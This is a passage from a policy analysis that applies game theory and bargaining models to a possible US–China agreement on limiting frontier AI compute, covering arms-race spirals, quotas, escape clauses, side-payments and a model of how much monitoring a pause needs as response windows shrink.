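Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In the 1950s Moscow refused on-site inspections, neither side expected to be able to verify limits, and the talks were largely propaganda. The model predicts this, because states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal that nobody could enforce. Serious talks began once monitoring was possible. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests, which they banned in 1963, and reconnaissance satellites later let them count missiles. The two sides then argued mainly over terms, such as which missiles would count, in the negotiations that produced the 1972 missile agreements.

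Fearon argues that monitoring was not the main obstacle even in the 1950s. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who expects export controls to widen the country's lead in AI could reason the same way today, and so could a Chinese official who expects domestic chips to catch up. If both did, both governments would wait. The verification work that IFP recommends for the AI dialogue comes before serious bargaining, and the hardest arguments about shares may begin only once that work succeeds.

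The evidence that patience itself causes delay is thin. Fearon cannot measure how patient governments are, so he compares kinds of agreement. States often argue for decades over borders, which they expect to be permanent, but settle quickly on joint currency interventions, which last weeks. That fits the theory, but the two cases differ in many other ways. Laboratory experiments can vary the horizon directly.

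If the theory is right, a five-year compute deal should be easier to strike than a permanent one, because the side that wins by holding out for better terms gains less. But each renewal would reopen the dispute. A credible deadline can also help. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

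### How fear of a committed racer spreads

Fearon assumes that both states would rather have a deal than race. But each government may doubt that the other does, and Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that even a small doubt can do a lot of harm.

In this model, two states decide once, at the same time, whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs c, which only the builder knows. If only one state builds, it also gains μ, and the other loses d, which is larger than any possible c. Every state therefore wants to build if it expects the other to. Most states would still prefer that neither built, but a state whose c is below μ, called a committed racer, builds whatever the other does.

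Suppose that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8, that d is 10 and that μ is 0.4. Then 5% of states are committed racers. A state with a cost of 0.8 is not one of them, but it still builds, because building avoids a 5% risk of losing 10 and gives it a 95% chance of gaining 0.4. Together these are worth 0.88, which is more than its cost. The same is true of every state with a cost below 0.88, so 11% of states build. This makes holding back more dangerous for states with slightly higher costs, so they build too, and the share rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Two governments that would both prefer restraint are therefore certain to race, even though each thinks it 95% likely that the other prefers restraint too.

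The spread never stops if, for every possible cost c,

F(c) × d ≥ c,

where F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is below c. The left side is what a state with cost c can expect to lose by holding back if every state with a lower cost builds. In the example it is 10c/8, which is always at least c. Restraint becomes possible if low costs are rare enough. If F(c) is (c/8)² instead of c/8, committed racers make up 0.25% of states, and the spread can stop when 0.3% build. Both sides may still race in that case, because each will build if it expects the other to.

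The spiral also requires each state to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one state's cost, restraint would be possible in the first example whenever that cost was above 0.88, which happens 89% of the time. A government that could prove its own cost of racing would therefore help both countries, even if its rival kept its cost hidden.

Talk can help as well, although it costs nothing and binds nobody. This is surprising, since every state wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. If tough states simply announced that they were tough and gentle ones that they were gentle, the race would still follow. Baliga and Sjöström find a less obvious arrangement that works. Before deciding, each state says either "Hawk" or "Dove":

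- States with fairly low costs say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither builds, because each has revealed that it is not a committed racer.
- States with high costs say Dove, and so do those with the lowest costs, including the committed racers. If both say Dove, the high-cost states hold back and the low-cost ones build.
- If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build.

The fairly tough states say Hawk because they care most about matching the other side's action, and after saying it they know what that action will be. The committed racers say Dove because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. A high-cost state that hears Dove therefore knows that its rival is not one of the fairly tough states, which would have built out of fear, so the reasoning that led everyone to build no longer holds.

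The arrangement requires committed racers to be rare. With the numbers of the first example, the paper's equations give a 44% chance that both states hold back, compared with zero without talk. If a smaller μ reduces the share of committed racers from 5% to 0.5%, the chance rises to 73%, and at 0.05% it is 90%. When the share is 5%, however, there is also a 24% chance that both states say Dove and one then builds against an unarmed partner. No form of costless talk can remove this danger entirely, because a committed racer gains nothing by revealing itself.

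Other models are less encouraging. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) finds that even minor misperceptions can prevent cooperation and that in many situations talking first does not restore it. A later survey, *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), concludes that in general only a binding treaty avoids the trap, which the United States and China cannot have. According to *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), one side's aggression provokes the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage, and otherwise deters it.

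For compute, much depends on μ, the gain from racing while the rival holds back. If a government believes that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, it is a committed racer and its assurances mean nothing. If both governments believe this, they are in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where talk cannot help. Repetition can make trust possible again, because a patient state, like the high-cost states here, then prefers restraint as long as the other side shows it too. Diplomats would then have to find out whether their counterparts are patient enough to care about the deal's future.

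The two countries would also have to find out how strong the other side is, which may be harder. *Causes of War* argues that if states know each other's strength but not each other's preferences, they would all accept a split in proportion to strength rather than fight. Such a split is self-enforcing unless striking first brings an advantage. If strength is also private, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, because strong states insist on larger shares, which gives weak states a reason to pretend to be strong, and only a risk of war deters them. Inspectors cannot easily see a laboratory's unpublished algorithms, so part of each country's strength in AI stays hidden.

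### Why equal states get equal quotas

If the negotiators agree on a cap, they still have to decide whether it should change when a country says its needs have changed. *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons* (Harrison and Lagunoff, 2013) studies this problem for carbon emissions. In its model, each country benefits from using a shared resource and from whatever all countries together leave unused. A country puts a weight θ on its own use and 1−θ on what remains, and only that country knows its θ.

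If everyone could see these weights, the best quota would let country i use the fraction

θ_i(1 − δγ)/n

of the remaining resource in each period. Here n is the number of countries and γ describes how the resource shrinks or regrows. A country with a greater need gets more. When the weights are private, the best self-enforcing quota replaces θ_i with its average value as everyone expected it at the start. Two countries that looked the same at the outset then get the same quota for ever, whatever they later report and however far apart their real needs drift.

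The model applies only loosely to compute. The shared resource could be the safety margin that remains before AI becomes too dangerous to control, with every large training run using up part of it. Suppose that each of two states has a high need for compute (θ = 0.6) or a low one (θ = 0.4), with equal probability, and that δγ is 0.9. If needs were visible, a high-need state could use 3% of the remaining margin per year and a low-need state 2%. Suppose instead that needs are hidden and each state reports its own. The table shows how much welfare, in the model's units, a state gains by claiming a high need instead of a low one if its rival reports honestly.

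| True need | Gain from the larger quota | Its own loss from the smaller margin | Net gain from claiming high need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| High | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A low-need state gains by exaggerating because it keeps all the benefit of the extra compute, while its rival bears half the damage to the shared margin. So both states would always claim high need and get 3% each. They would do better to ignore the claims and give each state 2.5%.

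Bringing the two quotas closer together would not make the reports honest. A low-need state that expected its rival to use 2.5% would, if free to choose, use 3.9% itself. Whenever both quotas on offer are below 3.9%, it prefers the larger one and makes whatever claim secures that quota.

Harrison and Lagunoff prove their result for countries that are patient enough, with δγ close to 1, and that cannot pay each other. They also assume that needs persist, so a country's need today is the best forecast of its need tomorrow. This persistence is the main difference from Yared's setting, in which a missed concession can raise later demands. A state with a one-year emergency can prove it by accepting a tighter limit next year, because extra compute is unusually valuable to it now. A state whose need is permanently high values next year's compute just as much, so the same offer proves little. A compute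 agreement would have to handle both temporary and permanent needs.

Enforcement is also easier in the model than it would be for AI. In the model, exhausting the resource is unboundedly bad for every country, so the threat of depleting it further can deter any country from cheating. For compute, the equivalent threat would be to race ever more recklessly, and a government that hopes to win the race may not fear that. A flat quota also becomes harder to enforce as needs diverge, because it offers nothing extra to the state whose need has grown.

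States that are unequal at the start can have different quotas, but only to the extent that both sides already recognise the difference. If both agree that the first state's expected weight is 0.6 and the second's is 0.4, their quotas are 3% and 2%, and later reports again do not change the quotas. Having more chips does not by itself justify a larger quota under this formula, because θ measures how much a country values use relative to restraint rather than its size. Larger countries could still get more if the agreement gave their welfare more weight.

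Negotiators would therefore have to settle almost everything at the beginning, and Fearon's result suggests that patient states would bargain hardest over such lasting terms. Each government would also have a reason to expand its compute before the talks, to appear to need more. The quota could still respond to some later changes. Harrison and Lagunoff note that information collected outside national governments' control could reduce the problem. A compute cap could depend on facts that both sides can check, such as measured improvements in algorithms, rather than on either side's account of its own needs.

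### Slack below the cap

Trade negotiators face a similar problem. In Amador and Bagwell's *On the Optimality of Tariff Caps* (2010), governments sign an agreement before they know how hard domestic industries will press for protection. Each government later learns privately how strong that pressure is and sets its tariff. Under certain conditions the best agreement is a cap, which sets a maximum tariff and lets a government under little pressure choose a lower one without explaining why. Bagwell and Staiger (2004) find in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* that the best cap gives governments more welfare than exact tariff levels would, and that governments often set tariffs below the cap.

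This works only if governments sometimes want less than the maximum. Suppose the best level of compute for a state, counting the effects on both sides, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the harm from missing it grows with the square of the error. Only the state knows this level, and it always wants a fixed amount more than that.

| Extra compute the state wants for itself | Best cap | How often the state stays below the cap |
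|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80% of the time |
| 30 | 70 | 40% of the time |
| 50 or more | 50 | Never |

When the state wants 50 or more beyond the joint optimum, the cap always binds, so it works the same way as the flat quota. Compute probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because part of the value of extra compute to one country is the lead it gives over the other, and that lead is worth nothing to the two countries combined. A state that lacks chips or electricity might stay under its cap, but it would do so because of the shortage rather than the cap. Real slack is more likely for uses that bring no military or research advantage, so negotiators could cap those separately and more loosely.

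### Escape clauses with a price

An escape clause lets a government temporarily exceed its limit. If there is no penalty for invoking it, a government will do so whenever it likes. Bagwell and Staiger offer an explanation for a World Trade Organization rule that imposes a penalty. After a government uses the clause to protect an industry, it must wait as long as that protection lasted before using it for the same industry again. They find that such a waiting period can raise the welfare that negotiating governments expect.

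The payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma show how much patience this takes. Restraint is worth 3 in a normal year and 1 in a bad one, while exceeding the limit when the other side holds back is worth 5. A one-year exemption is therefore worth 2 in a normal year and 4 in a bad one. If one year in five is bad and δ is 0.9, a state will save the clause for bad years only if each use suspends it for at least eight years. The clause is then available in fewer than two in five bad years. If δ is below 0.83, even losing the clause permanently is not enough to prevent misuse. A state with a δ above about 0.71 would keep the deal through a bad year even without the clause. The waiting period therefore makes the deal less painful for patient states but cannot keep an impatient one in it.

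An immediate penalty for using the clause depends less on the states' patience. In this example, any penalty between 2 and 4 would discourage false claims and still let a state in real trouble use the clause. Under old world trade rules, a country hurt by another's emergency tariff could withdraw an equivalent concession at once. A compute agreement could similarly let the rival exceed its own limit by a similar amount, but then both countries would be doing more of what the agreement is meant to prevent.

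Both kinds of price rest on the assumptions that the emergency is temporary and that the exemption ends with it. The second assumption holds only partly for compute, because a model trained under an exemption remains usable after the exemption ends. A permit to run existing models on more chips would be easier to reverse than a permit for a large training run. Governments can also cause emergencies or let others cause them. If political pressure can win an exemption, AI companies and armed forces have a reason to apply that pressure.

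### Side-payments

With payments, quotas can again depend on real needs. Harrison and Lagunoff prove that a suitable scheme of payments that add up to zero achieves the quotas that would be best if everyone could see every need. In the two-state example, one state's claim of high need leaves the other about 0.10 worse off, so a state that makes the claim should pay its rival that amount. A low-need state would then lose 0.04 by exaggerating, since the claim is worth only 0.06 to it. A high-need state would still gain 0.04 by telling the truth. If both claimed high need, the payments would cancel out.

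The scheme assumes that both states can afford the payments, value money in the same way, and pay on time. Harrison and Lagunoff doubt that it would work politically for carbon, because poorer countries with growing needs would have to pay richer ones. The United States and China could probably afford a large bill, but they would find it harder to accept paying their main rival. *Causes of War* describes a trap in which payments meant to buy peace make the recipient stronger and so more dangerous. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, a series of small payments can sometimes avoid this trap. Sharing technology instead of money would increase the worry about strengthening a rival.

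A state also has to pay for a larger quota before using it. Once it has trained a model, it has little reason to pay, and no court will collect the debt. The two governments could require payment before inspectors approve the extra compute. But the price must equal the harm to the other side, and each government would have a reason to exaggerate its own harm if negotiators relied on its estimate.

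## A model of monitoring costs and response time in an AI pause

Quotas, escape clauses and side-payments all assume that each side can see how much compute the other uses. But a state can break the limit in secret, and the deal then depends on how soon the other side finds out and whether it can still respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies this problem for a pause in frontier AI development. The main decision in Gan's model is how closely to monitor the other country, which the demanding state in Yared's model could not choose. Gan's model leaves out hidden costs, so each country knows what the pause is worth to the other.

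Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, because no evidence shows how much governments value survival or control over AI. The dates that follow are meant to show how the parts of the problem interact, not to forecast events.

### The moves and the payoffs

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI when it becomes able to automate programming, which is earlier than Plan A would pause, and they carry on with safety research. At a public review date, they make these decisions:

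1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of times per month that inspectors would find proof of a secret programme if one existed. The follower accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m in advance for the monitoring.
3. Each country decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
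4. If only one advances and inspectors find proof in time, the other chooses between restarting its own development and continuing to wait.

Each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at another 4. If neither gets ahead, each expects half the control, so its total payoff if it survives is 3. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

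| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and nobody responds (T) | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the model is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Of that, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs.

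### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Suppose that inspectors catch a secret programme in time with probability p. A country that is caught ends up in a race and gets 1.0. If it is not caught, it gets 3.2. Pausing is at least as good as this gamble when

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1−p) × 3.2,

which means that p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The fraction is (T−C)/(T−R), which also set the minimum δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. There the penalty was certain but came late, and here it comes within the block but is uncertain.

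The time available for catching the cheater is the response window, w. If proof turns up at random m times a month on average, the chance of finding some within w months is 1−e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, the countries need

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.0319. Monitoring at that minimum is very light. Inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and 68% of breakouts would succeed. This would deter a breakout only because the governments in the model care about nothing but the average outcome. A government that would accept no more than a 10% chance of a successful breakout would need six times as much monitoring.

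There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. Each could refuse the deal and get 1.0 from racing, so it accepts only if

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0,

or m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556. Even this maximum would catch a breakout within 12 months slightly less than half the time. In this example, then, no monitoring that both countries would pay for makes a breakout more likely to fail than to succeed.

The two bounds meet when 0.383/w equals 0.0556, which gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. Some level of monitoring both deters a breakout and is worth paying for if the window is longer than this, but no level does both if it is shorter. As in the repeated game, a long enough window makes restraint possible but does not ensure it.

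The result is only as reliable as the figure of 27. At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86, more than half of what it gains from the deal. Plan A estimates that verification would add at most about 1% to the price of a data centre. If that is right, and money is the main cost of monitoring, the baseline greatly overstates the cost of inspection.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

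The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. The model takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because many Chinese advances come from American algorithms and from training on the output of American models.

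A follower learns less from a leader as it gets closer, so the last part of the gap is the slowest to close. Suppose diffusion closes a share g of the gap each month, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. The time to catch up is then

ln(1+u)/g.

A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time are consistent if u is about 3.9 and g is about 13%. Diffusion would then supply 80% of the follower's progress. That share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead, but nobody has measured it directly.

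During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that it takes four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that complies for a year and then breaks out therefore starts with twice the research capacity it had a year earlier, although neither country's AI has improved. In the formula, u halves and the time to catch up falls from 12 months to about 8. The full model, in which research also speeds up as the AI improves, gives 8.6 months.

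| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. More monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would agree to it. A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' best models would see no warning, because the gap is still six months.

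A fixed standard for inspections fails for the same reason. A rule that inspectors must discover any breakout within ten months is good enough on the first day of the pause, but it is useless after a year, because a follower that broke out then would overtake the leader in 8.6 months. The standard would have to tighten as the pause went on, or the pause would have to end sooner.

The window shrinks only because compute grows. If neither country added chips, the window would stay the same length throughout the pause, and it would be somewhat longer than 12 months, because that figure already allows for the chips the follower adds while catching up. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable date would be month 10.9. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024,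 so six months is a reasonable guess for a world without limits.

But an agreement could set a slower rate of growth. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Compute would still accumulate, and the AI Futures Project itself describes the unused compute as "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves. A cap on the total stock of chips would address the cause directly, but it would also require both countries to give up the ordinary commercial uses of any chips above the cap.

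Negotiators could instead fix the length of the window and adjust the limits to preserve it. *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes this, borrowing from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. AI would be permitted only up to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The margin is that large so that even if the estimate is badly wrong, the real figure should still be at least one year. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the overseers could order the destruction of the most advanced permitted models. The agreement could also trade chips against capability, allowing up to N chips with a stronger model or 2N with a weaker one.

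In Gan's terms, this would keep w constant, so the pause would have no built-in end date. But somebody would have to estimate the breakout time, and the two governments would have good reason to disagree about it. Each downward adjustment would also be a new concession whose cost the other side cannot see.

### What brings the last date closer or pushes it back

The critical window is proportional to the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost lowers it to 3.45 months, and the pause can last until month 31.8. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so only 4.2 months remain by then. That is too little time for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule, and the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which is more than the follower needs even on the first day, so the two countries never reach a deal.

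Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. The baseline assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it has proof. If the leader needs one month to decide, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two, perhaps because Washington is arguing about what the evidence means, the last date falls to month 10.9, eight months earlier than in the baseline.

Proposing a longer pause does not make the last date any later. Gan recalculates the model for a slower takeoff, in which AI would need 36 months at full speed instead of 18 to surpass human scientists in every field. In that case, the last date is month 19.1, whether the countries propose a pause of three years or six. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring than the baseline, slower growth in compute, or other terms that make cooperation more valuable.

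One such term is matched safety research, which requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and has inspectors check that it does. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. In the simulation behind the model, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months, so the pause can last until month 25.5. The term is worth including as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

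These risk figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI. The simulated risk is then 80% in a race, 27% with a 12-month joint pause and 7% with a 24-month one. If the follower's programme instead continues and stays dangerous, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79%. A pause is then worth much less to both countries, unless the follower's safety work also improves.

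The leader could also try to slow the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip restrictions might do, lengthens it only to 13.3. The leader can improve security on its own, but chip restrictions are harder to combine with a deal because the follower may see them as hostile.

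Patience matters less here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the main game has no discounting. Gan notes that with discounting, late detection would hurt a cheater less, so the countries would need more monitoring, and the dates above are the latest for the stated inputs. An online supplement varies the discount rate, diffusion, compute growth, the cost of monitoring and the length of the takeoff one at a time. Compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most.

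The discount rate has less effect because a penalty in this model arrives within a year or not at all, so a leader can fear it without caring about the distant future. For a rough calculation, suppose a penalty that arrives after t years keeps only δ^t of its force. With a yearly δ of 0.9, the pause could last until about month 18 instead of month 18.9. Even with a δ of 0.5, which would be extremely impatient, it could last until about month 10.

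### Rivals of nearly equal strength

In the baseline, the follower depends heavily on the leader. The table shows what happens when the two countries are more alike, or when one of them expects to do better in a race.

| Case | Response window at the start (months) | Critical window (months) | Last workable date (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
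| Same gap, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 6.89 | 8.0 |
| Same gap, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
| Same gap, none from diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |
| Equal countries, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 6.89 | Never |
| Equal countries, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.89 | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 6.89 | 22.8 |
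| Leader expects 55% of control after a race | 12.0 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race | 12.0 | 11.15 | 2.9 |
| Leader expects 45% of control after a race | 12.0 | 5.39 | 25.7 |

A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits fully from every added chip. If it has as much compute as the leader, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring would make this otherwise unworkable deal viable, at least at the start, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months. An agreement between near equals can therefore depend on low inspection costs.

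The baseline may be too generous in this respect. It assumes the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. By the smuggling estimate given earlier, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which must be far more than 1.7% of the American stock. Either Chinese researchers get much less research out of each chip than American researchers do, or diffusion matters less than the baseline assumes. If diffusion matters less, the rows just below the baseline are closer to the truth.

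When two countries have the same AI and the same compute, the window must be defined differently, because a secret programme puts either of them ahead at once. Gan assumes that a breakout succeeds only when it has opened a lead of a certain size. If full-speed development at the start of the takeoff would take 12 months to make that much progress, the pause can last 12.4 months. This figure assumes that compute doubles every six months. If it doubles once a year, the same formula gives about 22 months.

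In the formula, the larger the lead a cheater needs, the longer the pause can last. Stopping well short of dangerous capabilities, as *AI breakout time* proposes, would increase that lead.

In the last three rows, the countries have unequal prospects in a race. If the leader expects 55% of the control over AI, the follower expects 45%. A joint pause preserves those shares, so it is worth less to the follower, while a successful breakout would still give it full control. The follower is therefore more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspectors. If the leader's share is 60%, the deal lasts less than three months.

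Export controls can lengthen the catch-up time, but if they also convince China that it would lose an open race, they make a breakout during a pause more attractive to it. The model treats these two effects separately and does not determine which is larger. It suggests that giving the weaker side more than it would win in a race could make the agreement last longer for both sides.

### When the threat to resume racing is not credible

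Monitoring deters cheating only if the victim would respond to what the inspectors find. When the proof arrives, the rival is already advancing. The victim then gets 1.0 if it races too and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Racing recovers its half of the control, which is worth 2 if the world survives. The world survives with a probability of 60%, so the expected benefit is 1.2. Racing also adds 0.6 in development costs and a loss of 0.2 from the added risk to the victim's survival. The benefit exceeds these losses, which total 0.8, so the victim's threat to race is credible.

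The victim's threat to race stops being credible if a race is dangerous enough. With the other numbers unchanged, the victim prefers to wait once the risk of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. Fear of a race makes restraint easier to sustain, as the earlier arithmetic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggested, but only while falling behind seems even worse than racing. Past that point, the victim gives way and the cheater knows it will, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

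Gan takes other inputs from a scenario whose risks are in this range. The AI Futures Project uses, as an example, a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed. In the simulation, this becomes an 80% risk of catastrophe when two countries race. At that level, the leader would not respond to a breakout at the start of the pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader would respond. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 until month 10.4, when the shrinking window ends it.

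If an agreement becomes enforceable only after six months, the countries would have to rely until then on something other than the threat of a race, such as trust, sanctions or an inability to hide anything large at short notice.

When the risk is low, the difficulty is instead that the countries gain little from pausing. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, a race carries 28%. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the deal lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline cost of monitoring and until month 5.3 at half that cost. In this model, an agreement is easiest when governments believe that a race is dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that they would refuse to join one.

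Plan A would make the penalty harsher. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a breakdown would trigger the destruction of all compute built since the deal began. Suppose this cuts a caught cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0.5. Inspectors would then have to catch 26% of breakouts instead of 32%, and the critical window would fall to about 5.4 months, nearly the same gain as from matched safety research. But if the victim also loses its new compute and ends up with 0.5, it would rather wait and get 0.6. A harsher penalty works only if the state that imposes it suffers much less than the cheater, which is the weakness Forethought sees in Plan A.

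A response that hurts the cheater without raising the risk of catastrophe, perhaps a chip embargo, would be a more credible threat than a race. The model does not include such responses, but they might widen the range of risks in which a pause can work.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most questionable step is its definition of success, which counts a breakout as decisive as soon as the follower passes the leader's halted AI. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day still loses the larger race, even though the leader waits the full 36 months. After overtaking, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its research moves at 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is the first to surpass human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because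 the follower could use it for a cyber attack or to threaten its rival. If only finishing first counts, this follower cannot achieve a decisive breakout, and the main concern becomes the leader's temptation to cheat.

In the model, a secret programme also runs as fast as an open one. A real secret programme would have to hide from inspectors and might have far fewer chips. With a quarter of the compute, research would go at half the speed, and by the constant-speed formula the follower would need about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. It is unclear how much a government could hide. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the plan's team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain.

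Hidden costs, the subject of Yared's model, would make this pause much more fragile. Because monitoring is expensive, both countries prefer the lowest level that deters a breakout, and that level leaves a country indifferent between pausing and breaking out. If pausing is slightly more costly for one country than the other believes, that country breaks out. Suppose that in one review block out of five, a country's cost of pausing rises by 0.25 and only that country knows when. To deter it in those blocks too, inspectors must catch 43% of breakouts rather than 32%. At the start this requires about 50% more monitoring, which the countries can still afford, but on a rough calculation the last date moves from month 18.9 to about month 5.

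Extra monitoring helps at least somewhat against this kind of hidden cost, because it makes secret cheating less attractive whatever the motive. It doesn't help when a state openly exceeds its limit and pleads hardship.

In the model, inspectors may miss a secret programme but never accuse an innocent country. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects that someone has to decide whether an anomaly in the compute records is an accounting error or part of a covert project. If false alarms turned one honest pause in ten into a race, each country's gain from the deal would fall from 1.5 to 1.35, and the last date would come at about month 16. False alarms could matter more through their effect on behaviour, because a leader who knows that some alarms are false may hesitate, and each month of hesitation shortens the window.

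Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. Counting those secrets would raise the cost of each unit of monitoring, one of the two inputs that most affect the last date. It could also make the two countries' costs unequal, since the one with more to hide would lose more from the same inspections.

The model also leaves out renegotiation. In the model, a programme that has begun to advance in secret cannot stop, so the victim can only race or wait. Real governments could also shut the secret programme down and return to the pause, which is worth up to 2.5 to each of them instead of 1.0. A cheater that expected this offer would have less to fear from being caught. The same objection applies to Yared's model, but here the punished state has actually cheated, so the other may find it easier to refuse to renegotiate.

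Finally, the game analyzes each review date separately and does not model repeated renewal. Renewal could help, because a country that breaks out would also lose later rounds of cooperation, so each government's patience would matter again. But it could also do harm, because if both governments can calculate that the pause will become unworkable around month 19, each has a reason to spend the preceding months preparing for the race. Much would depend on what is supposed to happen when the pause ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing treaties for guidance on this and finds it still unclear which conditions should decide when the limits on AI are relaxed.

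## Other models of an AI race between two states

In Gan's pause, the leader gives the follower nothing in return for its restraint, though it could offer technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when such a trade is self-enforcing.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader and a laggard accumulate AI discoveries one at a time, and the leader starts ahead. The same steps repeat in every period:

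1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with a fixed probability. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states.
3. The state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to hand over.

In each period after a discovery is made, it is worth α to a state that alone has it, or α/2 to each state if both have it. Any discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and leaves the winner better off and the loser worse off in every later period. Each state sees all of the other's actions.

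Under the deal, the laggard stops all research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If either side breaks these terms, both race from then on. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents, and the leader is certain to win.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, δ is 0.95, α is 0.9 and research has a 40% chance of success per period. One discovery in ten is transformative AI, which gives the winner a payoff of 1 per period and the loser a payoff of −4. Accidents from one state's research reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. The deal would last 25 periods on average, but it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up.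 If it is three or more, the leader expects to win without a deal, so it keeps its discoveries.

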